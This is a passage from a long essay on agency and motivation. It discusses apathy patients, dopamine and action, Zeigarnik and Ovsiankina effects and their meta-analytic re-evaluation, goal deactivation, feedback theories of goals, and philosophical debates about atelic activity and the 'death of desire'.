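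In the 1980s, French neurologists reported the case of a retired police officer of 64 who stopped asking for food, even after more than a day without it. When he did eat, he seemed equally satisfied by dishes he had once liked and dishes he had disliked. He reported no sadness and said that no thoughts came to him unless someone asked him something. In another case, a woman of 19 sat down on a bench in her village for a short rest, and her parents found her still there after sunset. On another day she lay down on a beach in the shade of an umbrella and got badly sunburnt because she stayed where she was when the shade moved.

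A 60-year-old university professor used to start work at three in the morning. After small strokes in the basal ganglia, he sat facing his neurologist in silence until the neurologist asked the first question, then gave a short, sensible answer. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. His intelligence and memory were intact. He still gave some of his lectures, but he said that he had to force himself to get up and that he ate only on principle.

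These patients have trouble continuing an action as well as starting one. The neurologists who treated the young woman wrote that a patient's activity tends to stop unless something outside keeps it going. Prompting fails in some cases, and *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* adds that any help it gives is temporary and that patients rarely recover much over the long term.

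*Disconnecting force from money* compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit with 13 people who had unmedicated Parkinson's disease. When the researchers told them how hard to squeeze a handgrip, the two groups did equally well. In another task, they could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The patients' skin conductance, which changes slightly with emotion, responded to the sums much as it did in the people with Parkinson's, but only the people with Parkinson's squeezed harder for larger sums.

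### What brought action back

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a 41-year-old man, KD, who had strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. He recovered physically within days, but lost his job and did not get around to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been enthusiastic about music, yet when he moved into a new flat he never set up his stereo because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. Tests showed that he was not depressed and had normal intelligence.

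The researchers measured how far reward affected KD's eye movements. In one task, a light turned from red to amber to green, and he had to look at a target as soon as it was green. A movement at the moment of the change earned £1.50, but one made 200 milliseconds later earned only about 20 pence. Since an eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds to prepare, the only way to win much was to start preparing during amber, at the risk of a ten-pence fine for moving too soon. In healthy men, 42 per cent of eye movements were early, compared with 8 per cent of KD's.

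He then took one dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. An hour later his early movements rose from 14 per cent in the first 100 trials to 43 per cent in the last 100. In a second task, which carried no fines, healthy people looked slightly faster toward the side of the screen that paid money than toward the side that did not. KD showed no such difference before the drug, but after it he looked toward the paying side 27 milliseconds faster. The difference disappeared when he stopped treatment for four weeks, so practice alone cannot explain it.

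Adam and colleagues later gave KD ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. He talked more readily, took more interest in events around him and found a job. His score on a test of initiative and interest returned to the normal range. He was only one patient, and the comparison of levodopa with a placebo involved healthy volunteers, not KD. But the effects came and went with the drugs, so the drugs probably caused the change.

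Mice without dopamine show a more extreme loss. In 1995 the geneticists Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter described mice they had modified so that the neurons that normally make dopamine could not. The mice seemed normal at birth, but within weeks they had almost stopped moving, eating and drinking, and they died with food beside them. Daily injections of levodopa kept them alive. Each injection made them active for several hours, during which they did most of their eating and drinking. Later experiments found that dopamine-deficient mice still preferred sweetened water to plain water.

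The mice are weaker evidence about starting an action than the patients are. Levodopa restored the mice's activity in general, and an animal that hardly moves may be unable to eat rather than just failing to start. People with auto-activation deficit, by contrast, can show that they are able to act by doing so when asked.

### Wanting, being able and starting

An agent that sits still may lack a goal, be unable to do what the goal requires, or fail to start, and all three look the same from the outside. A person who cannot move her legs may want to cross the room and try to. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* notes that some people with Parkinson's disease who can hardly walk may suddenly run in an emergency. They have kept the ability to run but usually cannot use it.

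It is harder to tell whether somebody lacks a goal or has one but fails to start. The retired police officer's body needed food, but he didn't ask for any and showed no preference between dishes. If eating was still a goal of his, it was unmet only in the first of the three senses. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* draws the same distinction for patients with a form of dementia, who may either fail to value things or fail to turn that value into action. The patients explored a room less than would be expected, even though it contained each patient's favourite food, drinks, magazines and music. That result does not show which of the two failures was responsible.

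The clearest cases of failing to start are people with adynamia, a lack of drive after brain injury. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, they often know what they want to do and talk about their plans, but cannot get going. Some clinicians call this avolition and describe people who fail to begin things on their own but can do them once someone tells them to. Such a person has a goal, believes it is unmet, and is able to pursue it, but does not move.

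This shows that the definition of agency leaves out a step between having an unmet goal and moving. Brain damage can remove that step while leaving the goal and the ability to move largely intact. This does not refute the definition. Under it, agents move because their goals are unmet, but they need not act on every unmet goal. People put off letters they mean to write, for example.

Locke could say that the missing step is uneasiness. The patients seem to support this, since many report no distress and do very little. KD seems much like Locke's contented pauper, who sees that wealth is better but does nothing to get it. The professor is harder for Locke to explain. He reported no appetite or enthusiasm, yet he ate on principle and got up because he ought to. Locke could answer that the thought of a duty made the professor slightly uneasy, and the effort it took him to get up may be a sign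 of that. The grip experiment raises a different problem. The patients' skin conductance changed in response to the money but their effort did not, so an emotional response can occur without leading to action. However, a change in skin conductance is not the same as feeling a lack.

### What "self-initiated" can mean

The volunteers and patients show that "self-initiated" has at least three meanings. Neuroscientists usually mean that no outside stimulus set off the movement. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation*, for example, describes behaviour that begins "without an external stimulus". Causal theorists of action mean that the agent's own reasons or intentions caused the movement. Some philosophers mean that the agent started it spontaneously, without needing a prior reason or intention.

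| Movement | No outside trigger? | From the agent's own reasons? | Spontaneous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student in Libet's task flexes a wrist | Yes | Yes, but not at that particular moment | Perhaps in its timing |
| A volunteer chooses which charity gets $1,000 | No | Yes | No |
| The professor answers his neurologist's question | No | Yes | No |
| The hand of a person with Parkinson's disease shakes | Yes | No | No |

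The first meaning is the easiest to test but the least useful for defining an agent. It includes the tremor, which nobody does on purpose, and excludes a considered gift to charity. Even so, it distinguishes what the patients can do from what they cannot. The professor answered questions for his own reasons, using his own knowledge, and could presumably have refused, but he had lost the ability to begin a conversation without being asked a question.

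The second meaning fits the definition of agency better, and it allows for an outside prompt. The dog that smells its food and walks to the bowl can still count as starting its own walk. Libet's students also qualify, because they moved to do what the experimenters had asked. Unlike the patients, they could carry out such a request later, at a moment nobody had chosen for them.

Carl Ginet and Timothy O'Connor defend the third meaning. As Schlosser explains, they accept that reasons may influence, even decisively, how an agent uses its power to start actions, but they hold that the agent can also use this power for no reason and without prior intent. O'Connor explains the power as causation by the agent, while Ginet holds that an action begins with a mental act that needs no cause.

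The students in Libet's task had a reason to flex their wrists and had agreed beforehand to do it, so their movements are not clear examples of such an action. At most, they lacked a reason for moving at one moment rather than another. The movements that surprised them come closer, since they recalled no urge beforehand. But they still had a general intention to move at some point, and it is not obvious that a person starts a movement they don't expect.

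The accumulator model makes Ginet's and O'Connor's views harder to defend. If Schurger and colleagues are right, noise determined exactly when the movement began. The movement would then be spontaneous, in that no reason explains its timing, but the agent would not have determined the timing either. O'Connor could reply that a fluctuation only creates an opportunity to move, which the agent still has to take. In the model, however, a movement follows whenever the signal crosses the threshold, unless something stops it in the last moments, so the model has no role for a separate act of starting. A voltage recording could not rule out such an act, but it gives no reason to believe in one.

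The patients offer Ginet and O'Connor better support. A person with adynamia has plans and abilities but does not start, as one would expect if starting were a separate power. But a causal theorist can explain the same case as a broken link between the person's intentions and movements. KD's recovery fits that explanation better. Dopamine drugs made his eyes move faster toward the rewarded side, and he found a job. The drugs did not make him move at random or for no reason.

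## An interrupted task

Healthy people often go back to an unfinished task without anyone asking them to. In the 1920s the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his students in Berlin tried to explain why. Lewin proposed that forming an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person carries it out. He called this tension a quasi-need. It works much like hunger or thirst, but it comes from adopting a goal rather than from a shortage in the body.

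While the tension lasts, certain objects prompt the person to act. In Lewin's example, a woman who means to post a letter notices a postbox in the street. After posting it, she walks past the next postbox without noticing it. If posting the letter had simply linked postboxes with posting in her mind, the next one should have prompted her at least as strongly. She would also lose interest in postboxes if she gave the letter to a friend to post.

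Lewin's tension resembles Locke's uneasiness, except that Lewin did not define it as a feeling. This makes it easier to test, since nobody has to report it. If the tension lasts until the goal is reached, interrupting a task should leave the tension in place. Lewin's theory therefore predicts that people will remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones and will resume the unfinished ones when they can.

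### Are unfinished tasks easier to remember?

Lewin's student Bluma Zeigarnik tested the prediction about memory. *Das Behalten erledigter und unerledigter Handlungen* ("The Retention of Completed and Uncompleted Actions"; Zeigarnik, 1927) reports her main experiment, in which 32 people worked through 18 to 22 short tasks. She let them finish half the tasks and interrupted the rest. Immediately afterwards, she asked them which tasks they remembered. For each person, she divided the number of interrupted tasks recalled by the number of finished tasks recalled, and these ratios averaged 1.9. Psychologists now call better memory for unfinished tasks the Zeigarnik effect.

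*Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025), a meta-analysis of 59 publications, shows that averaging each person's ratio of interrupted to finished tasks exaggerates the effect. Suppose one person recalls eight interrupted tasks and four finished ones, and another recalls four interrupted and eight finished. Their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, even though together they recall 12 of each. Averaging the numbers of tasks first and then dividing is safer, and gives 1. The difference also matters for real data, including a large replication by Annie van Bergen in 1968.

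| Data | Average of each person's ratio | Ratio of the average numbers recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Zeigarnik, 32 people | 1.90 | 1.61 |
| Van Bergen, 220 people | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| All publications with the necessary figures | 1.13 (7 publications) | 0.99 (38 publications) |

Zeigarnik's result remains large by the safer measure, but the combined result shows no advantage for interrupted tasks. For eight publications, including Zeigarnik's, Ghibellini and Meier could also calculate an effect size called *d*z, the average difference between the two kinds of recall divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. It was 0.15. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 56 per cent of people would recall more of the interrupted tasks than of the finished ones.

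The effect may appear only in some circumstances. Ghibellini and Meier suggest that Zeigarnik's volunteers took her tasks more seriously than volunteers do today, because professors had great authority in the 1920s. Their own figures do not support this very well. When experimenters presented the tasks as a test of ability, which should have made people take them seriously, the ratio was only 0.88, compared with 0.96 in neutral conditions and 1.07 in deliberately relaxed ones. Ghibellini and Meier answer that pressure affects people differently, because those who fear failure may prefer to recall what they finished. In a 1953 experiment by John Atkinson, people with a strong desire to achieve showed the effect under pressure, with a ratio of 1.24, while those with a weak desire showed it when relaxed (1.27). But across the seven publications that measured this desire, it made little difference.

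Zeigarnik thought results were weak when people treated the question as a memory test, because they then try to recall everything, and this effort can hide the effect of the tension. That may be true, but it means that a failure to find the effect hardly counts against the theory.

The largest ratio in the meta-analysis does not support Lewin either. In 1963 Alan Baddeley gave 28 members of the military a minute to solve each of 12 anagrams and showed them the answer if they failed. They later recalled almost twice as many answers to the anagrams they had failed to solve as to those they had solved. An unfinished goal is an unlikely explanation, because they had already seen the answers. Ghibellini and Meier suggest that unexpected failure may itself be memorable.

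### Do people resume them?

Maria Ovsiankina, another of Lewin's students, tested the prediction about resumption. In her 1928 study, 28 people did between 8 and 12 tasks each. She interrupted them and then watched what they did when they had a chance to go back. Sometimes she left them free to do as they liked, and sometimes she gave them something new to do. The resumption rate was 91 per cent, including cases in which people only showed a tendency to resume.

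Across the 21 publications that Ghibellini and Meier combined, the resumption rate was 67 per cent, with individual results ranging from 36 to 100 per cent. *Interruption science as a research field* reports a similar pattern in everyday life, where people never resume about a quarter of interrupted activities.

Ghibellini and Meier compare the 67 per cent resumption rate with a "chance rate" of 50 per cent, but nothing in the experiments justifies that baseline. A person left alone with a half-finished puzzle might pick it up just to pass the time, and might equally have picked up a new one. To measure the effect of interruption, researchers would need to know how often people start a similar new task or repeat a finished one. Ghibellini and Meier treat the 67 per cent figure as indicative because the studies measured resumption in different ways.

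Some of the studies offer better evidence than the overall rate does:

- In 2020 Max Birk and colleagues interrupted 875 people playing an online game with a message about a network problem, which asked them to wait for 60 seconds. About 74 per cent dismissed the message and went on playing. Boredom could explain this, but a minute is not long to wait.
- In the 1930s Wera Mahler found that people returned to interrupted tasks even when they had interesting alternatives.
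- Käte Lissner and, later, Mary Henle found that people were less likely to resume a task after doing a similar one. Lewin would say that the similar task had discharged some of the tension, though people may also have had enough of that kind of task.
- In 1982 Kenneth McGraw and Jirina Fiala found that students resumed a jigsaw puzzle less often if they had known beforehand that they would receive money for taking part.

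An interruption leaves a goal unmet only if the person had adopted that goal. The students who expected money may have aimed to take part, not to finish the puzzle. If so, they had already met their goal when the experimenter stopped them, and only an observer would call the task unfinished.

A study of people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, suggests that people may resume a task without remembering it. In 1969 Abraham Malerstein interrupted patients at a puzzle, gave them a different task and then left the room. Some went back to the puzzle even though they could not recall having worked on it. But they had 20 minutes to fill, and Malerstein acknowledged that something in his manner or remarks might have encouraged them.

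Lewin's claim that an interrupted goal keeps affecting behaviour has held up better than his explanation. He expected the same tension to improve memory of the task and make people resume it, but only resumption appears at all reliably. In 1993 Thomas Goschke and Julius Kuhl replaced tension with activation. They proposed that an intention stays slightly more active in memory than other material, usually without reaching awareness. This could help a person notice an opportunity to act without helping her list her unfinished tasks.

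### What completion does

Researchers can measure activation by how quickly people recognise words. *Aftereffects and Deactivation of Completed Prospective Memory Intentions* (Möschl, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) reviews 36 studies of what happens to an intention after people carry it out. In the method that Goschke and Kuhl introduced, people memorise two short lists of actions, such as the steps for setting a table and for clearing a desk. They then learn which list they must perform, see strings of letters, and decide as fast as possible whether each is a word. Before they perform the actions, they tend to recognise words from the list they must perform faster than words from the other. In 1998 Richard Marsh and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared once people had performed the actions.

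Jens Förster, Nira Liberman and Tory Higgins reported a similar change in 2005. Their volunteers searched a series of pictures for a particular combination that included a pair of glasses. Between sets of pictures they had to recognise words, some of them related to glasses, such as "professor" and "read". They recognised these words faster than unrelated words while they were still searching, and more slowly once they had found the combination. The slowing was greater when they had expected to succeed and stood to gain by it, and it wore off with time. Förster and colleagues concluded that the mind suppresses a goal after fulfilling it, which would clear the way for the next one.

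Förster's later work is in dispute. In 2015 three statisticians commissioned by the University of Amsterdam found strong statistical evidence of "low veracity" in eight of his papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Yet another investigation casts doubt on Förster's findings* (2015). Förster has denied manipulating data. Two of his co-authors, Liberman and Denzler, objected in *Evidence can only strengthen a prior belief in low data veracity* (2015) that the report relied entirely on statistics. The report covered only papers from his years in Amsterdam, which began after the 2005 paper, so it is not evidence for or against that paper. The result from Marsh's laboratory is useful partly because it is independent.

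Another possible explanation for the slower recognition is that the word "professor" reminds people of the task they have just finished, and the memory distracts them. Möschl and colleagues point out that suppressing a goal and continuing to think of it could both slow people down in this kind of test.

Other experiments test whether people carry out a finished intention again, which is a clearer sign that it is still active. In *Controlling Intentions*, Bugg and Scullin (2013) had students decide whether strings of letters were words, and told them to press the Q key if they saw either of two target words, such as "corn" and "dancer". In the first 80 trials, the target words appeared four times for some students and not at all for others. A message in capital letters then told everyone that this task was finished and that they should not perform it again. The target words appeared ten times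 in the next 260 trials.

None of the 26 students who had already pressed Q for the target words pressed it again. Of the 27 who had never had the chance, 56 per cent pressed it at least once. In a second experiment the figures were 0 and 46 per cent. A third group in that experiment learned that the task was cancelled before the first 80 trials began, and 40 per cent of them later pressed Q anyway.

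These results fit Lewin's postbox example. Carrying out the intention seems to have ended it in a way that an instruction to drop it did not. The results are harder to reconcile with the definition of agency, because the students who pressed Q by mistake had no unmet goal to act on in any of the three senses. They had been told to drop the goal, and pressing the key achieved nothing. They may have briefly believed the task was still on, or the target word may have led them to form the intention again. If neither happened, an abandoned goal can start a movement much as a habit can.

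Yet rats were more likely to keep pressing a lever for unwanted pellets after long training, whereas Bugg and Scullin's students found it easier to stop after pressing Q four times than after never pressing it. The number of repetitions may explain the difference. Bugg and Scullin describe an experiment by Jessica Pink and Chad Dodson in which people responded to a target either once or ten times. Distracting them later led to more mistaken responses only in those who had responded ten times. A few repetitions may help people register that they have done something, while many may begin to form a habit.

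An intention can persist after someone has carried it out, even a few times. Möschl and colleagues review studies in which an old target reappears. In most of them, the target slows people down or leads some of them to respond to it again. This happens more often when the target is conspicuous, the surrounding task has not changed or people are distracted. Older adults seem to be at greater risk. The samples were mostly small, between 9 and 40 people per group, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Möschl and colleagues conclude that a finished intention loses activation gradually. Their everyday example is someone who takes a dose of medicine twice, and they suggest putting the bottle out of sight after the first dose.

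### A plan in place of completion

In *Consider it done!* (2011), E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister tested whether the tension from an unmet goal lasts until the person reaches it. After people thought about their unmet goals, thoughts of those goals distracted them while they read something unrelated, words connected with the goals came to mind more easily, and they did worse on anagrams. All of these effects disappeared when people first made a specific plan for meeting the goal, even though they had not yet met it.

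The people who made a plan knew that their goal was still unmet. The plan could stop the intrusive thoughts without changing their emotions about the goal, so it did not work by making them feel better. Masicampo and Baumeister conclude that a plan suspends the drive to reach a goal until the time set for acting. John Locke similarly thought that people can suspend a desire without losing it, although he meant pausing to examine the desire rather than waiting for a set time to satisfy it.

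A plan is like the forecast that makes a thirsty mouse stop drinking, because both stop activity when the goal is likely to be met later. But the mouse has already swallowed the water, and its body will absorb it whatever the mouse does next, while a planner still has to do the task. The plan should therefore bring relief only if she means to keep to it. Masicampo and Baumeister found roughly this, as the people whose thoughts stopped intruding were those who went on to carry out their plans.

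This finding suggests a different purpose for the tension. A person with several goals cannot pursue them all at once, and thinking about an unwritten letter would distract her during an exam. The intrusive thoughts would be useful if they kept her from forgetting the letter, but she would no longer need them once she had decided when to write it. The same reasoning may apply to work left unfinished on a Friday. According to *Ovsiankina's Great Relief*, unfinished work makes it harder to recover over the weekend, and doing some of it on Saturday may help. Masicampo and Baumeister's results suggest that deciding on Friday when to do it might also help.

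Researchers have not always been able to replicate findings about active and satisfied goals. For example, *Many Labs 5* describes a 2008 experiment with 98 people, in which subtle cues to be active or inactive affected how much people did afterwards if they had not yet satisfied the goal. A 2015 replication with 105 people did not produce the predicted pattern. The 2008 experiment used cues that people might not notice, whereas Masicampo and Baumeister's volunteers knew what their goals were. Even so, large replications would make the finding about plans more secure.

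### Setting a harder goal

Lewin's theory explains why people work until they reach a goal, but not why they so often set another one afterward. The same question applies to the theory that the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier developed from the early 1980s, which explains human action by negative feedback. In their theory, a person compares the present state with a standard, acts to reduce the discrepancy, and compares again.

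Carver and Scheier arrange these standards in a hierarchy. Someone who wants to be a good friend decides to visit a friend in hospital, which means catching a bus, so she walks to the stop. Each goal sets the standard for the one below it. When she reaches the stop, she has finished walking but still has to get to the hospital. The top goal, being a good friend, is a maintenance goal, so no single visit completes it.

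They explain feelings by another feedback process, which compares a person's rate of progress with the rate she expects. Progress slower than she expects feels bad, while faster progress feels good and lets her ease off. This differs from John Locke's account, in which lacking something is itself uncomfortable. A driver 50 miles from home on a clear road may be content, while one stuck at a level crossing at the end of his own street is not.

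Albert Bandura objected that reducing discrepancies is only half of human motivation, because people also create them by setting new goals. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who studied how goals affect performance at work, made much the same objection. Suppose a runner whose best time over 10 kilometres is 52 minutes sets herself a target of 50, which creates a discrepancy of two minutes. She trains until she reaches the target, reducing the discrepancy to zero, and then sets a target of 48. She has created a new two-minute discrepancy by raising her own target, whereas a thermostat does not raise its own setting when the room reaches 20 degrees.

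Edwin Locke added that if people only wanted to get rid of discrepancies, they could choose easier goals. The runner could have made 52 minutes her target and met it without training. In Bandura's view, people create a discrepancy by setting themselves a challenge, then use feedback to meet it. They do this partly for the satisfaction of achieving something hard, and success gives them the confidence to try something harder.

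Some research on interrupted tasks fits this view. Ghibellini and Meier describe a 1986 experiment by Johnmarshall Reeve and colleagues, in which students competed at puzzles and the experimenters arranged for some of them to win. Winning made the students more likely to resume an interrupted puzzle, but it had a greater effect on how long they then spent on it. Students also showed interest in the puzzles after completing them, when no tension should have remained.

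Carver and Scheier can reply that the runner has a higher goal, such as being a good runner. Running 10 kilometres in 50 minutes was a step toward that goal but did not meet it. She sets a new target, which creates a discrepancy at one level, to reduce the discrepancy at the level above. This also answers Edwin Locke's point about easy goals, since a target of 52 minutes would have brought her no closer to being a good runner.

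The reply explains the runner's behaviour, but if the only evidence for the higher goal were the new target, it would explain almost any behaviour. It would then be true in the way that Mises's claim about contentment is true. To test the reply, researchers would have to identify the higher goal before the runner reaches her first target. Suppose one runner wants to enter a race that requires running 10 kilometres in 50 minutes, and another wants to beat her sister, whose best time is 47. The first should be satisfied with 50 minutes, and the second should keep going until she can run just under 47. Researchers could also change the higher goal, much as psychologists make a food unpleasant in the devaluation test. If the sister improves to 45 minutes, the second runner's target should change too.

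The test becomes harder if the runner wants to be as fast as possible. Like the bacterium climbing a gradient, she can tell better from worse, but she has no standard from which to measure a discrepancy. Carver and Scheier could say instead that she wants to keep improving at a certain rate, which is a maintenance goal with a definite standard. If her time stayed at 50 minutes, she would fall short of it.

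Suppose the runner aims for 50 minutes and unexpectedly runs 48. She is now ahead of the rate of progress she wanted, so this version predicts that she will ease off for a while. Bandura would instead expect the success to make her more confident and her next target more ambitious. A test of the two predictions would have to use a single success, because Carver and Scheier accept that people who repeatedly do better than they expected come to expect more of themselves.

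## A walk taken for its own sake

A woman walking home from work has finished when she reaches her front door, and if rain stopped her halfway, she would not have walked home. After supper she goes out again, just to walk. She has no destination, and no point on her route would complete the walk. If rain drives her indoors after ten minutes, she may be sorry that the walk was short, but she has still been for a walk.

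People can feel drawn back to an interrupted task because they still have something to finish. The woman can end her evening stroll anywhere without leaving anything unfinished, so it is hard to see what unmet goal keeps her walking.

### Complete at every moment

Aristotle, in *Metaphysics* (book IX, chapter 6), distinguishes movements from actualities by whether someone who is doing a thing has already done it. A man building a house has not yet built it, and a man learning something has not yet learnt it. Aristotle calls building and learning movements, and says that every movement is incomplete because it aims at an end it has not yet reached. Someone who is seeing something has at the same time seen it, and the same goes for thinking and for living well. He calls seeing and thinking actualities, in which the end is already present. If living well were a movement, he adds, it would have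 had to cease at some time, as slimming does.

Aristotle lists walking among the movements, which seems to count against treating an evening stroll as an actuality. Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, follows the scholar Aryeh Kosman in taking Aristotle to mean walking from one place to another. On a rival reading, actualities are static and not things a person does, so no stroll could be one. Setiya grants that the passage is notoriously difficult. But whatever Aristotle meant by his example, the stroll clearly passes his test for an actuality, since a woman who is out walking has already walked.

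Setiya's own distinction uses two terms from linguistics. A telic activity, such as walking home or writing an essay, has a point at which it is finished. An atelic activity, such as going for a walk or spending time with friends, has no such point, so one can stop it but not complete it. A telic activity can still be repeated. The woman can walk home every evening, but each time she finishes when she arrives. Setiya writes that someone engaged in an atelic activity is "already there," since she need do nothing more than she is doing now to be engaged in it.

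A person can take the same walk both to get somewhere and for its own sake. Setiya told MIT News in *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* that most of what people do fits both descriptions. A woman may walk home through the park partly to get home and partly because she likes walking. If a friend offers her a lift, her answer will suggest which mattered more. The two kinds of walk differ in what she wants, which someone watching her walk could easily miss.

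Setiya uses the distinction to answer the nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought that all willing comes from lack and therefore from pain. Schopenhauer also believed that people who get what they want become bored because they have nothing left to pursue, so life swings between pain and boredom. Setiya thinks this exaggerates the pain. A scientist can want to solve a problem without suffering until she solves it, and she can enjoy her progress. But he agrees there is something self-defeating about caring only for things one can complete, "as if you were to make friends for the sake of saying goodbye".

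Schopenhauer's argument rests on the assumption that people's ultimate aims are all telic, meaning that they can be completed, so anyone out for a stroll must be going somewhere or restoring her energy for another task. The definition of agency, on which an agent moves because its goal is unmet, rests on much the same assumption.

### The next step as a goal

A goal of having been for a walk would not explain why the woman carries on, because she would meet it within a few minutes. If she wanted exercise, or wanted to reach the river and come back, the definition would apply easily, but she would no longer be walking just to walk.

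A defender of the definition could say that the unmet goal moving the woman at any moment is her next step. Once she takes it, the following step becomes the goal. The walk would then be a series of small actions, each of which starts with an unmet goal and ends when she meets it, as the definition requires.

The woman does guide each step, but the steps do not explain the walk. She would take much the same steps if she were walking home, so they cannot account for the difference between the two walks. She also isn't attached to any particular step. If a fallen branch blocks the path, she can walk the other way without failing at anything. And the defender has to explain why, after one step, she takes another instead of standing still. The obvious answer is that she wants to go on walking, which is a maintenance goal that no step completes.

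Some activities do not even have steps. A man watching the sea does one continuous thing, and nothing in it marks where one goal ends and another begins. Even if we divided his watching into seconds and said that his goal was always the next one, he would have that goal only because he wants to go on watching.

Like Frankfurt's driver coasting downhill, the woman has no error to correct. But she moves herself instead of relying on gravity, and she wants the movement itself.

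### Plato's healthy man

The wish to go on walking may still fit the definition, because the rest of the walk has not happened yet. Plato uses this kind of argument in his dialogue the *Symposium*. Socrates gets the poet Agathon to agree that everyone who desires something lacks it, then considers the objection that a healthy man may want to be healthy and a rich man may want to be rich. Socrates answers that the healthy man already has his present health, whether he wants it or not. He wants to stay healthy in the future, and he does not yet have that future health, so he still desires something he lacks.

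By the same reasoning, the woman lacks the rest of her walk. But "unmet" then means much less, because every future state is absent now, even one that is certain to come about. The woman who put on a coat before going out into the snow at least expected to be cold without it, but a healthy man need not expect to fall ill. His goal of staying healthy is unmet only in that the future has not arrived, and since it is a maintenance goal, he will never finish meeting it. If "unmet" means no more than this, we cannot use the claim that agents stop when they have met their goals to predict when the woman on the walk will stop.

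Socrates' answer may also misdescribe what some people want. Lauria, in *The Logic of the Liver*, imagines Sally, who wants to walk for an hour and denies that she wants to walk for longer. When the hour is up, she still wants to walk. Lauria uses the example to show that a desire can last without being a desire for something to last. The healthy man probably does want to keep his health, but a woman enjoying a stroll may want to walk at each minute without any wish about the minutes ahead.

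### The death of desire

Philosophers have developed Plato's idea into a principle sometimes called the death of desire, which says that a desire ends once the person knows that what they desire is the case. *Introduction* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017), which opens a collection on desire, lists this principle among the dogmas of the subject. Its example is a person who wants to climb Mount Etna and loses that desire once she has climbed it.

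Whether a person still wants something depends on whether they believe they have it, just as the woman went back to lock a door that was already locked because of what she believed. In one of Lauria's examples, Sam stands in front of Niagara Falls but thinks he is looking at Victoria Falls, so he still wants to see Niagara. The person also has to be fairly confident that the desire has been met before it ends. Someone who thinks that a friend's plane has probably landed safely can still want it to have landed safely.

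The principle is supported largely by how strange it sounds to deny it. In Lauria (2017), *The ‘Guise of the Ought-to-Be’*, Sam looks at Niagara Falls, knows what he is looking at, and says that he wants to see Niagara Falls. His friend Mary is astonished. Lauria says Sam could want to go on seeing the falls, but that would be a different desire. Lauria finds it just as odd to intend to do something you believe you have already done.

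Lauria also tries to explain this by arguing that desiring something means representing it as what ought to be. A desire should then lapse once it is met, as a requirement does. If Sam ought to answer a question and then answers it, he no longer ought to answer it. Lauria admits that general requirements are different. People who respect others are still required to respect them, and they can still want to.

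Sam's odd remark is weak evidence, however, because people often say "I want" to get something. Saying it about something one already has would therefore be misleading, even if it were true. Alonzo Fyfe's blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 28* (Atheist Ethicist, 2018) describes another version of the scene, in which Sam climbs to a lookout, sees the falls and immediately asks where to have lunch. This would astonish Mary too, though we might expect it if his desire had just ended. Fyfe suggests that Sam has a single desire throughout. Before he arrives, we call it wanting to see the falls, and afterwards we call it wanting to go on seeing them.

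The philosopher Chris Heathwood has a counterexample about the present. A miser has left his dirty car outside, and it starts to rain. A neighbour supposes he would prefer to have it in the garage, but the miser says he wants the car right where it is, because the rain will clean it for free. Lauria answers, much as Socrates would, that the miser wants the car to stay there, and points out that the miser would be disappointed if it vanished a moment later. But Lauria concedes that Heathwood's description can also explain the disappointment, so the example does not settle the matter.

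Graham Oddie's counterexample is harder to answer. Oddie (2017), in *Desire and the Good*, argues that desires are essentially evaluations, and people can clearly go on valuing what they have. As Atheist Ethicist retells the example, a woman wants God to exist but is sadly resigned to believing there is no God. She comes across an argument that convinces her God exists, and she is happy. Then she learns of a flaw in it and sinks back into doubt and disappointment. Oddie thinks the best explanation for both her happiness and her disappointment is a single preference that lasts through all three stages.

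Socrates' answer does not help much here, because the woman need not fear that God will stop existing, and a wish about tomorrow would not explain why she is happy today. A defender of the principle could say that gladness replaces her desire while she believes. But the gladness and the desire have the same object and seem to come from the same concern. Lauria quotes Thomas Hobbes, who held in the seventeenth century that desire and love are the same thing, but that we say "desire" when the object is absent and usually "love" when it is present. If he was right, we may stop using the word "desire" when the object is present, but the attitude itself can survive.

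### Caring without being moved

The woman's wish never moved her to make God exist, since nobody can do that. It might have moved her to look for arguments, and she might have stopped once she found a convincing one. A desire can therefore stop moving someone without ending, and Oddie's example shows only that a desire can persist.

Another of Oddie's examples separates the two more clearly. *On Desire 2018. Part 11* (Atheist Ethicist, 2018) describes an imagined history in which Hillary Clinton wants to become the first female president of the United States and wins the election. She can no longer try to become the first, because she already is. Yet she feels satisfied the next day, and Oddie argues that she could not feel this if the desire no longer existed. Fyfe thinks her desire has changed from making something true to keeping it true. That would fit the presidency, which she could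 lose, but not the distinction of having been first, which nobody can take away. She could care about that distinction for the rest of her life without doing anything to keep it.

Other desires continue to guide action even when they are satisfied. Fyfe points out that his fear of deep water persists on dry land and keeps him from going in.

A desire may also stop moving someone to act while it is still unmet. Lauria imagines a Romeo who still wants Juliet to fare well but whose depression has taken away any disposition to act. Something similar seems to happen to real people with adynamia, who talk about their plans but cannot get started.

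### Cancelled desires

Some desires seem to end neither satisfied nor frustrated. In *Desire and Satisfaction*, Shaw (2019) discusses a 2008 argument for this by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley. Tom wants to eat but then loses the desire. If he eats anyway so as not to offend his host, he doesn't seem to have satisfied his earlier desire. If he goes to bed without eating, that desire doesn't seem to have been frustrated either.

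McDaniel and Bradley call such a desire cancelled. On their account, every desire has an object and a condition, and if the condition fails, the desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated. Tom wanted to eat on condition that he still wanted to, and he no longer does. Conditions can also concern the outside world. Suppose a woman wants to have an umbrella with her if it rains, and it doesn't rain. Her desire seems to lapse whether or not she brought one, much as a bet on a football match is void if the match isn't played.

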